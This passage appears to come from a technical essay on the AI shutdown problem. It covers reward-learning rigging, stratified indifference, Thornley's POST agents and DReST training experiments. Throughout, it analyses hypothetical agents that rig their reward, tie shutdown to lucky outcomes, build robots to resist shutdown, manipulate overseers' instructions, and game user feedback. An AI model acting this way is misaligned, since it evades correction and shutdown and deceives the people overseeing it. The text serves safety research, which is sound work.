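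The difference matters because an agent that can't change the average may still choose when each reward applies. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that plays white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails, and normally earns a reward of 1 for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule that decides which colour's victory earns the reward, without changing which side it will play. The probability that the rule rewards a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But after the reversal, the agent earns its reward by losing, whichever side it plays. If it wins half its games and can lose whenever it likes, the reversal raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 1.

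### The wristband robot

The concert robot from the discussion of effective disbelief loses points at the door for ID checks and corrected mistakes. At the bar, it gains or loses points depending on whether the people it serves have wristbands. The bar reward is a compound reward, which multiplies the reward for each event by that event's indicator and adds the results. Armstrong and O'Rourke define compound rewards only for unriggable events, but the robot can easily affect who has a wristband.

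Each part provably works well alone. With only the first, the robot never asks for ID and gives wristbands to visitors who look adult. With only the second, it serves exactly those visitors who have wristbands. When the two are added together, it gives everyone a wristband. For a visitor who looks underage, refusing a wristband is worth 0, while giving one loses 1 in the two cases out of 300 where the visitor is underage and a human checks, and gains 1 in the other 298.

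The policy counterfactual replaces the event X with another event, Y: "X would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy." For the robot, the default is to check everyone's ID. Only adults would then have wristbands, so Y is simply "the visitor is an adult". In general,

I_Y(h) = Σ_s Pr(s | h) × Pr(X | s, default policy)

where s is the state of the world at the start. The agent may learn more about s, but it can't change it, and Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that Y is unriggable. The default can be a terrible policy to follow. Checking every ID scores −1 per visitor, but the robot only needs to predict what would happen if it did so.

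With Y in place of X, the robot's expected rewards are

| Robot's first action | Visitor looks adult | Visitor looks underage |
|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | 0.333 | −0.007 |
| Refuse a wristband | 0.327 | 0 |
| Check ID | −0.333 | −0.667 |

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot therefore gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. The robot gains only a little by choosing the correct wristband, because the wristband no longer affects the reward for serving a drink. Its only reason to choose correctly is the 1% chance of a human check, which penalises a mistake and may reveal the visitor's age.

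This also means that people can't use wristbands to control the robot. If a manager cut the wristband off a drunk adult to stop further service, the robot would keep serving, since this visitor would have had a wristband under the default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method is unsuitable when people want the actual event to control the agent.

For that purpose they offer the causal counterfactual, which counts the drinks only in rare cases where the robot can't affect the outcome. Let Y0 be "a human checks the visitor and finds a valid ID" and Y1 be "a human checks the visitor and there is no valid ID". A drink gains 1 in the first case, loses 1 in the second, and otherwise counts for nothing. The general definition has four requirements:

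- the agent can't rig either event;
- each event is never more probable than the outcome it stands for, whatever the agent does;
- each event is independent of the reward it multiplies;
- the agent can never rule out both events.

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that once X is certain to happen whatever the agent does, the agent acts to maximise the reward meant for X, and likewise if X is certain not to happen. The robot gives wristbands to visitors who look adult and serves people who have them at the bar. The third requirement also rules out coupling, which unriggability alone would allow. Taylor's hidden die works the same way. The causal counterfactual shares its main drawback, which is that the agent plans for cases that hardly ever occur.

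### Keeping the average weights fixed

Armstrong wanted a scheme that would count every case at its true probability, so that the agent would bet sensibly. In weight translation, the weights of two rewards, R0 and R1, add up to 1. Suppose both weights start at 0.5, and an action would reduce the expected weight of R0 to 0.3. The scheme then adds 0.2 to R0's weight after every observation that might follow the action, which restores the average to 0.5. If this would take a weight above 1 or below 0, the scheme uses the closest permitted weights that still have the right average. The weights can change a great deal as the agent learns from its observations, but its actions can't change the weights' expected values.

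Armstrong thought that this solved the lottery problem, because tying R0 to a win leaves its average weight at one half. But the agent can still gain from the tie. Suppose R0 counts the result of the fair lottery and R1 ignores it. If the agent does nothing, R0 has a weight of one half after both wins and losses, and the ticket scores 0. The agent instead arranges for people to choose R0 only if the ticket wins. R0 then has a weight of 1 after a win, and its weight w after a loss has to satisfy

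0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × w = 0.5

so w is about 0.495. The ticket's score is now

0.01 × 1 × 99 − 0.99 × 0.495 × 1 = 0.5

The agent has gained 0.5 because R0 counts twice as much after a win as after a loss. If w0 is the weight of R0, the total score is

E[w0] × E[R0] + E[1 − w0] × E[R1] + Cov(w0, R0 − R1)

Translation fixes the average weights in the first two terms and leaves the covariance alone.

| Scheme | Score of the fair lottery when R0 depends on a win |
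|---|---|
| Conditional objective | 99 |
| Fixed weights of one half | 49.5 |
| Weight translation with no limits on the weights | 0.99 |
| Weight translation with weights between 0 and 1 | 0.5 |

In the third row, R0 has a weight of 1.49 after a win and 0.49 after a loss. Armstrong considered allowing such weights because they simplify the calculation, although R1 then has a weight of −0.49 after a win.

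This scheme is a large improvement on the first two because it doesn't divide by the probability of the condition, so the agent can no longer increase its gain without limit by making the win rarer. The gain is at most half the standard deviation of R0 − R1, because a weight between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most one half. But the agent can still increase the standard deviation of R0 − R1 by raising the stakes. If it bets 100 on a fair coin and ties R0 to winning, R0 has a weight of 1 after a win and 0 after a loss, and the bet scores 50 on average.

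An agent can also exploit a fixed average without gambling. Suppose an owner has yet to choose whether the agent should cook or tidy, and each choice is equally likely. The agent may prefer to toss its own coin and start work at once. The average weights stay the same, but the owner no longer chooses the task.

### Sorting cases by what people would have chosen

Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, proposed a way to remove the covariance too. The scheme sorts the possible cases by which reward people would have chosen if the agent had taken a default action, and scores each case by that reward whatever they choose in reality. An action a is worth

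Pr(R0 chosen by default) × E[R0 | a, in the cases where R0 would have been chosen]

plus the same expression for R1.

In the example, a ticket wins with probability 10%, and people are equally likely to choose either reward. After a win, the AI can use the money to raise the reward that people chose to 1. Without a win, R0 is worth 0 and R1 is worth 0.5. If the AI does not interfere with people's choice, R0 averages 0.1 and R1 averages 0.55, so its score is the average of the two, 0.325.

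The AI can also make people choose R0 if the ticket wins and R1 if it loses. The chosen reward is then worth 1 if it is R0 and 0.5 if it is R1. This plan scores 1 under a compensation scheme that raises the value of R1 to match R0, and 0.75 under fixed weights of one half.

Under stratified indifference, the tie is worth 0.3, which is less than leaving people alone. When people would have chosen R1, a winning AI now spends the money on R0, so R1 averages 0.5 instead of 0.55. Nothing improves when they would have chosen R0. For the fair lottery, the tie is worth 0, because R0 counts in the same half of the cases whether the AI wins or loses.

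Armstrong argues that the older schemes fail because of how the probabilities change. Suppose an action made R0 worth 1 and R1 worth 0.5 regardless of the draw, while an unrelated process lowered the chance of people choosing R0 to 10%. The final situation would look the same as after the manipulation, but the gain in R0 would be real, and the stratified score would be 0.75.

### What the theorems guarantee

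Unriggable processes do have one advantage. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for such a process never sacrifices reward with certainty. A policy sacrifices reward with certainty if every one of its possible outcomes is worse than every possible outcome of some other policy, according to all the reward functions the agent might learn.

A riggable process can make such a sacrifice worthwhile. Suppose the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother costs the child 1 under both rewards. Asking the mother yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields 1, so the child asks the mother. Yet asking the father would have been better under either reward. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the reward functions of any riggable process can be relabelled, in a way that preserves mixtures of them, so that the best policy makes this kind of sacrifice.

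Their other main theorem is that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average rewards after every history, provided that one allows a large enough set of environments. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a post from 2021, explains this with a world where a ghost has already chosen the child's career and will possess whichever parent the child asks, so the child is learning about a fixed fact. If the parents' answers in the ordinary world are independent and equally likely, the child's observations have the same probabilities in both worlds.

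The theorem offers limited protection, because the equivalent process has the same average rewards and therefore the same best policy. The chess agent's process also has an uninfluenceable equivalent, and an agent maximising the equivalent reward would still reverse the rule and lose on purpose. The equivalence works by allowing environments in which the coin's result depends on whether the agent reversed the rule. If the coin lands the same way whatever the agent does, no reward fixed by the coin alone reproduces the original process.

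According to the 2021 post, a process that can be influenced rarely stays unriggable for long. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and now thinks there is a 70% chance she will say "banker", while the father's chance remains 50%. The child can raise the probability of banking by asking the mother instead of the father. Finding the ghost's diary would change both probabilities equally, since the same fact determines both answers.

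### Simulations with two parents

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas on a four-by-three grid. An agent can walk to its mother, its father, some money or a stethoscope, and loses 0.1 per move. The money is worth 10 to a banker, and the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. If the agent asks neither parent, the banker and doctor goals each have a weight of one half.

The standard agent adopts the goal named by the first parent it asks. The counterfactual agent adopts the goal its mother would have named if it had gone straight to her. Both learn by trial and error, and Armstrong and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 runs. They counted the mother's answer as correct.

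| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own measure | Standard agent, by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Agreement on either answer, equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what its mother will say but still goes to ask her, because only her actual answer gives the banking goal its full weight. The counterfactual agent goes directly to the money. In the second row, the standard agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids both and takes the money, which still has a weight of one half. In the third row, it asks its father because he is closer.

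The third result depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the father's answer had been the correct one, the standard agent would have done nothing wrong. The first two results are stronger evidence against riggable learning, because skipping the pointless trip in the first row is better under both goals, and the parents agree in the second.

### Why facts outside the agent's reach block the exploit

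Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the general remedy with a reward written on paper in an envelope. An agent that has to maximise the reward written there an hour ago can only find out what the paper contains, whereas one that has to maximise the reward that will be there in an hour can write its own. Designers can instead ask for the reward that would have been there in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but its own note is no evidence of what people would have written. The same construction, with a suitable default policy, turns any learning process into an uninfluenceable one.

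In the lottery, the device changes which reward people choose after a loss, but not which reward they would have chosen if the agent had followed the default. The covariance between R0's weight and the draw is therefore the same whether or not the agent builds the device, so the agent gains nothing from building it.

Such an agent may still bet on the facts that determine its reward. If it doesn't know whether people wanted paperclips or staples, it will accept a bet that gains one paperclip if they wanted paperclips and loses a million if they wanted staples. This bet is sensible if the reward is right, because the agent loses paperclips only when nobody wanted them.

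The outcome therefore depends on the default. Taylor pointed out that people would probably never shut down an AI that did nothing. If the default is inaction, shutdown has a weight close to zero, and the AI has almost no reason to shut down. A more active default might lead people to press the button sometimes, but the designers would have to know that the default itself doesn't manipulate anyone.

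Like an agent that plans with interventions, this one needs a causal model. Suppose the child's goal is whatever the mother would have said, and the father says "doctor". In the ghost's world, the child could conclude that the mother would have said "doctor" too, but if the parents answer independently, the father's answer is no evidence about hers. The child can't tell these two worlds apart by observation.

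### The loss of the actual switch

Taylor also applied stratified indifference to the shutdown button. Suppose some people are patient and would leave an inactive AI running, while others are impatient and would shut it down. The AI tries to find out which kind it is dealing with and shuts down only if they are impatient. If patient people press the button because something the AI does alarms them, it may ignore them. Armstrong confirmed this reading and noted that the agent has no particular incentive to preserve the mechanism people use to choose.

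In a related result, Carey and Everitt later showed that an agent can act on people's inferred values without leaving them in control. In their example, an AI manipulates a human into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the human really wanted, and does that instead. It shuts down whenever it should, but if the human's values changed so that they simply wanted the AI to obey them, the same policy would score −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. Carey and Everitt prove that, as long as people remain vigilant, only an AI that obeys them and preserves their vigilance is sure to do at least as well as shutdown under every such change.

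An uninfluenceable reward doesn't prevent side effects on people, either. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study AI systems whose actions can change what people want. One objective they examine scores outcomes by the preferences people would have had without the AI. In one example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he wouldn't pursue it on his own. An assistant with this objective encourages him to become one, because without its influence he would still want to be a poet. Once he is a poet he hates the life, but the objective doesn't count his new preferences.

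Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. They also tried restricting the AI to policies that let people's preferences develop as they would have without it. In most of their examples, the best remaining policy was to do nothing.

The problem also appears in trained systems. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes language models trained on user feedback that manipulate users into giving better ratings without making the users better off. The paper calls this feedback gaming and reserves "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to people, such as to their values.

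Another approach is to stop agents from planning for later rewards. *MONA* (2025) gives each action an immediate reward and an approval score from an overseer who considers the action's longer-term effects. The paper proves that, in its causal model, the agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward, while an ordinary reinforcement learner may have an incentive to control them all. A wristband robot trained this way would have no reason to admit teenagers in order to sell them drinks later, but it would still have an incentive to influence the overseer's approval.

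Designers may have to accept some rigging. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so to make one unriggable, designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Uninfluenceable processes can also have terrible goals. *Reward function learning: the learning process* gives the example "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite". The post suggests that a small amount of rigging may be acceptable in exchange for a process that responds to people, and that researchers should try to measure and limit the rigging.

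## Agents that ignore how likely each shutdown time is

Designers could also train an agent to have no preference about when it is shut down, instead of trying to give shutdown the correct value. Thornley's example of the agent that discovers facts, which made this look hopeless, assumes complete preferences. This means roughly that any lack of preference between options disappears once one of them improves slightly. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents with incomplete preferences instead. Such agents can still gain by making their shutdown depend on chance events. Thornley acknowledges this but expects it to do little harm in practice.

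### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Under Thornley's definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A customer might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. These choices are not strange, but assigning each flavour a single number can't represent them.

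The length of a run is the number of time steps before the agent shuts down. The proposed condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

- the agent has preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length;
- it has no preference between any two runs of different lengths.

A paperclip-making agent that satisfies POST always chooses five paperclips over four if both runs are equally long. It chooses at random between a short run with five paperclips and a long run with a million.

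Thornley responds to the worry that the agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown by arguing that a capable agent in the real world always chooses between gambles, each of which gives every length at least a small probability. An agent that assigned a length zero probability could never revise that probability, whatever it saw, and would accept absurd bets against that length.

POST can be extended to gambles by requiring that the agent have preferences only between gambles that give positive probability to the same set of lengths. Thornley derives this requirement from POST and three other conditions. The first is that the agent prefers one gamble to another only if it prefers at least one of its possible runs to at least one of the other's. The second rules out circular preferences. The third is that if the agent has any preferences between gambles whose lengths only partly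 overlap, it has them in the clearest cases, where one gamble very probably gives a better run and never gives a worse one. The proof constructs six gambles, each of which beats the next in this way, with the last beating the first. An agent with any preferences between gambles whose lengths only partly overlap would therefore have circular preferences.

### Refusing to pay for a different length

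If the ice cream shop picks a flavour by spinning a wheel, a customer who has no preference between any of the flavours won't bribe the owner to bias the wheel. Thornley expects that capable agents likewise won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when they have no preference between them. Combined with the condition on gambles, this implies Neutrality, the principle that if two gambles have the same possible lengths, and the first is better given some length and at least as good given every other, the agent chooses the first.

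In the paper's example, an agent can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it.

| Choice | Paperclips if the run is short | Paperclips if the run is long | Chance of a long run | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip at either length.

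Thornley thinks this covers almost every case, since an agent can nearly always use the resources it would need to resist shutdown to pursue its goal instead. An agent might still block its shutdown by accident, such as by building a paperclip factory on top of the button because the site is convenient. Several independent ways of shutting the agent down would make such an accident unlikely to matter.

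### Neutrality+ and its weights

Neutrality often leaves a choice open. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option is better in a short run and the second in a long one. To settle such cases, Thornley derives a stronger principle, Neutrality+. The agent chooses the gamble X with the highest

Σ_l u_l(X_l)

where X_l is the gamble X given that the run has length l, and u_l is the expected utility of a gamble over runs of that length. The investment scores 0 + 3 = 3 and the quick dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. An expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by Pr(l | X), the probability of that length under the gamble.

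The derivation first assumes that the agent obeys the standard axioms of expected utility within each run length, which gives a separate utility function for each length. Trainers then set the exchange rate between lengths by making the agent indifferent between suitable pairs of gambles. For instance, suppose a run is equally likely to be short or long. If the agent is indifferent between getting an extra dollar if the run is short and getting one if it is long, then the two dollars count equally.

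Suppose X has a higher total than Y but does worse at some length. Thornley replaces X with a slightly worse gamble that makes every length equally likely. Neutrality implies that the agent prefers X to this replacement. Thornley then moves small amounts of utility between lengths in the replacement. The agent is indifferent to each move, and after enough of them the gamble is at least as good as Y at every length and better at some. Neutrality then implies that the agent prefers this gamble to Y. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it must also prefer X to Y.

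Neutrality+ is a sum of conditional objectives. Each u_l(X_l) is an average over only the runs of length l, which involves dividing by Pr(l | X). This is the fixed-weight objective from earlier, with run length in place of the button's position. The sum has no explicit weights because the utility scales set them. To make the agent act as if length l were half as likely as length m, designers make a dollar at length l count as much as 50 cents at length m.

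A neutral agent can give short runs whatever weight its designers choose, but it can't treat that weight as something its actions affect. Thornley considers the ability to give short runs weight an advantage over the schemes of Armstrong and Holtman, whose agents plan as if shutdown will never come and so invest for a future they probably won't have.

### The fair lottery with early shutdown

Suppose the agent's run can be short or long, and the ticket's result counts in both. If shutdown is independent of the draw, short and long runs both average 0, so playing scores 0. If the agent instead builds a device that shuts it down early after a loss and keeps it running after a win, short runs average −1 and long runs average 99.

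| Plan | Short runs | Long runs | Score with weights of 1 and 1 | Score with weights of 0.01 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't play | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Play | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Play, early shutdown after a loss | −1 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Play, early shutdown after a win | 99 | −1 | 98 | 0 |

Coupling therefore raises the score, because the loss happens 99 times in 100 but the formula gives it only the fixed weight of a short run. No choice of weights prevents this. If the weights add up to 1, the better of the two devices scores at least 49.

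If both weights were 1, the agent would pay up to 49 for the device, because the cost counts once for each run length. If the early shutdown came before the ticket could cost anything, short runs would average 0 and the device would score 99.

### What Thornley says about managing the news

Thornley expects neutral agents to manage the news in two ways. They may commit themselves to shutting down after bad news, as in the lottery, or to resisting shutdown after good news, as in his main example.

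An agent earns $1 at each of the first two steps, and a coin toss determines what happens next. If the coin lands badly, the agent earns nothing at step 3 and shuts down at step 4. If it lands well, there is an 80% chance that people will shut the agent down at step 3. Otherwise, it earns $3 and shuts down at step 4. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands well, reducing the chance of shutdown at step 3 from 80% to 20%.

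| Plan | Average given shutdown at step 3 | Average given shutdown at step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't interfere | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Build the robot for free | 2 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| Build the robot for $1 | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 |

Building the free robot is better given one length and no worse given the other, so even plain Neutrality requires the agent to build it. The robot resists shutdown, which Neutrality was supposed to stop the agent from doing.

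Thornley points out that the agent has to commit before the toss, as in the earlier schemes, because it won't pay to resist once it knows the result. Commitments also use up resources. The last row shows that a $1 robot isn't worth building, but by the same arithmetic the agent would build one for 40 cents, and larger stakes would justify a more expensive robot.

He then argues that the agent won't pay to hide what it is doing. Suppose a hidden robot costs $1 and leads to immediate shutdown with 1% probability, while a visible one costs 50 cents and leads to immediate shutdown with 99% probability. The agent prefers the visible robot because it is 50 cents better off at every later length and ignores how unlikely those lengths have become. People can then see the robot and shut the agent down. (With these numbers, an agent that follows Neutrality+ would rather build neither.)

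If commitment takes little effort and the easiest method happens to be hard to notice, Thornley expects the agent to shut itself down immediately unless it gets the very best news. Bad luck then has no time to affect its earnings, so the bad cases don't lower the average for any run length, and the longer runs contain only the best luck. The agent would then gain little by also resisting shutdown, and would resist no more often than it got the best news.

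### How much of this follows from the conditions

The preference for the visible robot follows from Neutrality if people who discover the robot respond by shutting the agent down. If they destroy the robot and leave the agent running, discovery lowers the agent's average in long runs, so the agent may have reason to disguise the robot if that takes few resources. One reader raised a similar worry about an agent that sends a drone to remove someone standing in the way of a factory. If other people would shoot the drone down, the agent has a reason to hide it. Thornley replied that people would probably just shut down an agent that wasn't resisting, which is a reasonable guess about people but doesn't follow from the agent's preferences.

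The assumption that the commitment requiring the fewest resources will be easy to see is also a guess. A robot is easy to notice, but a few lines of code that end the program after a losing draw could require few resources and be easy to miss, even if the agent doesn't try to hide them.

The claim that agents need a device to commit themselves is hard to reconcile with another part of the proposal. Agents with incomplete preferences can fall for money pumps, series of trades that leave them paying for something they could have had for free. Thornley answers that such an agent can make a plan and stick to it. But an agent that sticks to its plans could also decide before the toss to resist after good news, and do so without a robot. Designers would have to make the agent stick to its plans only when choosing between options it has no preference between.

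The agent wants different things before and after the news, which also gives it a reason to rewrite its own preferences in advance. Thornley recognises this and gives much the same reply, that rewriting them is likely to be difficult, use up resources and be visible.

Shutting down after all but the best news is safe, but the agent doesn't get much work done, since with the lottery it shuts down 99 times in 100. This behaviour is less safe if the agent can't reach its own switch and has to provoke people into using theirs. Suppose it commits to causing damage d after a loss, and people always respond by shutting it down early. Short runs then average −1 − d. With equal weights, the plan beats not playing if d is below 98. With a weight of 0.01 on short runs, the plan beats not playing if d is below 9,800. The agent with the 2015 correction would accept unlimited damage here, so Neutrality+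 is an improvement. But the less weight designers give to early shutdown, the more damage the agent will accept to cause it.

### Survival as evidence of power

A neutral agent may also benefit from selection without building anything. Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt suggested cases in which the length of a run is evidence about the agent's abilities. In Thornley's version, an agent that resists shutdown and survives learns that it is powerful, so it expects to make 10 paperclips in long runs, compared with 3 if it doesn't resist. In short runs, it makes none if it resists and one if it doesn't. Neutrality doesn't rank the two options, but with equal weights on long and short runs, Neutrality+ favours resisting by 10 to 4.

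Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore resist as feebly as it could, which in his example raises its chance of a long run from 10% to 10.01%. He also expects agents to be more uncertain about whether people will let them continue than about their own power, and surviving without resistance is evidence that people will let them continue. Both effects should fade as the agent learns more, while the disadvantage of resisting remains.

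### The price of ignoring the probabilities

Neutral agents can act recklessly because they ignore how their actions change the chance of early shutdown. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it isn't shut down early. Working leads to early shutdown with 1% probability and stealing with 99%, so working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. The agent steals anyway, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley proposes shutting the agent down and retraining it to value obeying the law, which is possible because it doesn't resist.

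Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares the agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay, whether or not he goes to jail. The tax-dodger overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had considered a similar example, in which a car owner can pay someone to protect a parked car. The reasoning fails for the owner because he would rather pay and keep an intact windshield than save the money and find it smashed. A POST agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one.

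That answers the charge of inconsistency, but the agent still performs worse. Thorstad notes that the loss has no upper limit, since an agent that chooses at random how long to run keeps doing so however much more it could achieve in a longer run. Thorstad also doubts that the loss is worth accepting, because the usual arguments that agents would resist shutdown on the brink of catastrophe need further assumptions and evidence.

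A neutral robot will still take some ordinary precautions, such as waiting for a gap in traffic, because Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, and being hit by a car doesn't count. But it won't spend resources to keep its signal receiver working, since that would only change the probabilities of different shutdown times. POST also doesn't guarantee that anything the agent creates will allow shutdown. However, Thornley argues that the easiest way for an agent to get help is to copy itself, and that the copies would be neutral too.

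### Training agents to vary their length

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) tested a way to train simple agents to satisfy POST. Each agent moves around a small grid collecting coins. In the main example, a run lasts four moves, or eight if the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

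The measure of usefulness was the expected fraction of coin value the agent collects, out of the total available at the length it chooses. The measure of neutrality was the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

The training method, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), groups runs into a series. In run number i, the reward is

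λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × (coins collected / most coins available at that length)

where n is how often the agent has already chosen this length in the series, k is the number of lengths, and λ was 0.9. A length that has come up once more than its even share pays 10% less. The agent can't tell which run of the series it is in, so it can't simply alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected reward is as useful and as neutral as possible by their measures.

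After 131,072 runs, the DReST agents averaged 0.9945 for neutrality and 0.900 for usefulness. Agents with an ordinary reward averaged 0.199 for neutrality and 0.936 for usefulness. When rewards were not divided by the most coins available, the DReST agents' neutrality still stayed above 0.5, even if the coin for one length was worth ten times the coin for the other.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and language models. On unfamiliar grids, two kinds of DReST network scored about 0.74 for usefulness, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for their ordinary counterparts. The first version, in April, also reported near-maximum neutrality for a language model. An October update traced some of the language-model results partly to the order of the answer options and replaced them with new experiments on four models. After DReST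 training, these models scored 0.65 to 0.88 for neutrality when choosing between shutdown times, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training.

The more demanding test was whether models trained on run lengths known in advance would also refuse to accept lower scores for a better chance of late shutdown. In one prompt, a legal brief scores 3 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. The model can raise the chance of late shutdown from 35% to 75%, but this lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The average score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximises the average accepts, while a neutral agent declines. A second set of prompts offered smaller gains.

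| Share of answers that pay to influence shutdown | Ordinary training | DReST | Ordinary training, small gains | DReST, small gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST improved every model, and random answering alone can't explain the two results below 50%. But on the main test, all four models still paid to influence shutdown about two-thirds of the time or more. They learned to vary their choice of length much better than they learned Neutrality.

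None of these experiments let an agent tie its shutdown time to whether it gets lucky. The grids contain no chance events. In the prompts for language models, the shutdown time is uncertain, but the score depends only on the model's action and the shutdown time, so there are no lucky cases to select. A suitable test would also make the score depend on a coin toss, and let the agent choose to be shut down early if the toss goes badly.

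In such a setting, the DReST reward could itself encourage coupling. It gives more reward for run lengths that have occurred less often than their even share, so an agent that saved long runs for rare wins would have its reward scaled up when it won and scaled down when it lost.

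## Evidential decision theory and paying for good news

The lottery device, like the arm in the coin example, does not help an EDT agent that maximises plain utility, because the agent still counts the losing tickets when it averages over outcomes. EDT has a different weakness, which arises only when the agent's act is correlated with a chance event that is already settled.

The formulas for EDT and CDT show how large the effect can be. Write V(a, K) for the utility that both theories expect from an act a against a fixed background K. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

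EDT value − CDT value = Cov(V(a, K), Pr(a | K)) / Pr(a)

This has the same form as the gain from coupling, with the agent's own act as the condition. It is positive if the agent is more likely to do *a* when the background is one in which *a* turns out well. The draw doesn't affect whether the agent builds the device, so Pr(*a* | *K*) is the same for winning and losing tickets, and the covariance is 0.

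Yudkowsky and Soares give a small example where it isn't 0. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and the agent then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If the agent is almost certain that it takes $1, it believes that it would take $100 only if a ray had hit it. Under EDT, taking $100 is then worth 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the agent takes $1 and confirms its belief. An EDT agent that expected to take $100 would value that at about 100 and taking $1 at 1 − 1,000 = −999. A CDT agent takes $100 whatever it expects, because taking the money doesn't cause a ray to hit it.

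### Lewis's charge

In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), Lewis granted that EDT gives good advice when the causal relations suit it, as they very often do. But he argued that in Newcomb problems it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" about things the agent can't control, and that it commends "the ostrich as rational". He acknowledged that many philosophers who understood the issues very well disagreed.

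*An odd decision theory* (Pruss 2025) gives a starker version of Cheryl's banana problem. A gene causes a horrible death and makes people very likely to choose one flavour of ice cream over another, so under EDT everyone should choose the other flavour, however much worse it tastes.

Newcomb's problem doesn't support Lewis's charge very well. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that FDT also recommends taking one box, and not because one-boxing is good news. So does cohesive decision theory, which says people should do what they would have wanted, at the beginning of their lives, to bind themselves to do. A better test would be a case where EDT recommends an obvious waste of money and the other theories don't.

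### A letter about a scandal

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an AI that has made a fortune on the stock market. It has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours, and it thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million.

An honest researcher has read the AI's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million if asked, and sends a letter asking for the money in exactly two situations:

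- there is no scandal and the AI would pay;
- there is a scandal and the AI would refuse.

The letter explains the whole procedure but does not say whether there is a scandal. Once the AI has read it, paying implies that there is no scandal and that the loss is $100 million, while refusing implies that there is a scandal and that the loss is $150 million. An EDT agent therefore pays, although paying does not affect whether there is a scandal.

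The waste is visible when one includes the cases where no letter arrives.

| AI's response to a letter | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Letter; loses $100 million | No letter; loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuses | No letter; loses nothing | Letter; loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The letter has the same role here as the shutdown button. Its arrival depends on a chance event, and the AI's readiness to pay determines whether it arrives with good luck or bad. If we average only over the cases with a letter, paying does better by $50 million. An EDT agent that has read the letter is in effect maximising an objective conditional on the letter arriving. Conditioning on an observation is ordinary learning, but this agent's own disposition affects when it makes the observation.

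A CDT agent refuses to pay, because paying can't change whether the scandal has happened. But a real threat can exploit a CDT agent. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a researcher can release a virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the AI sends $100 million within a day. The researcher releases it only if the AI is almost sure to pay. After the release, paying saves the AI at least $50 million, so a CDT agent pays, and the researcher can predict this. The researcher would not release the virus if the AI were sure to refuse.

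### Termites

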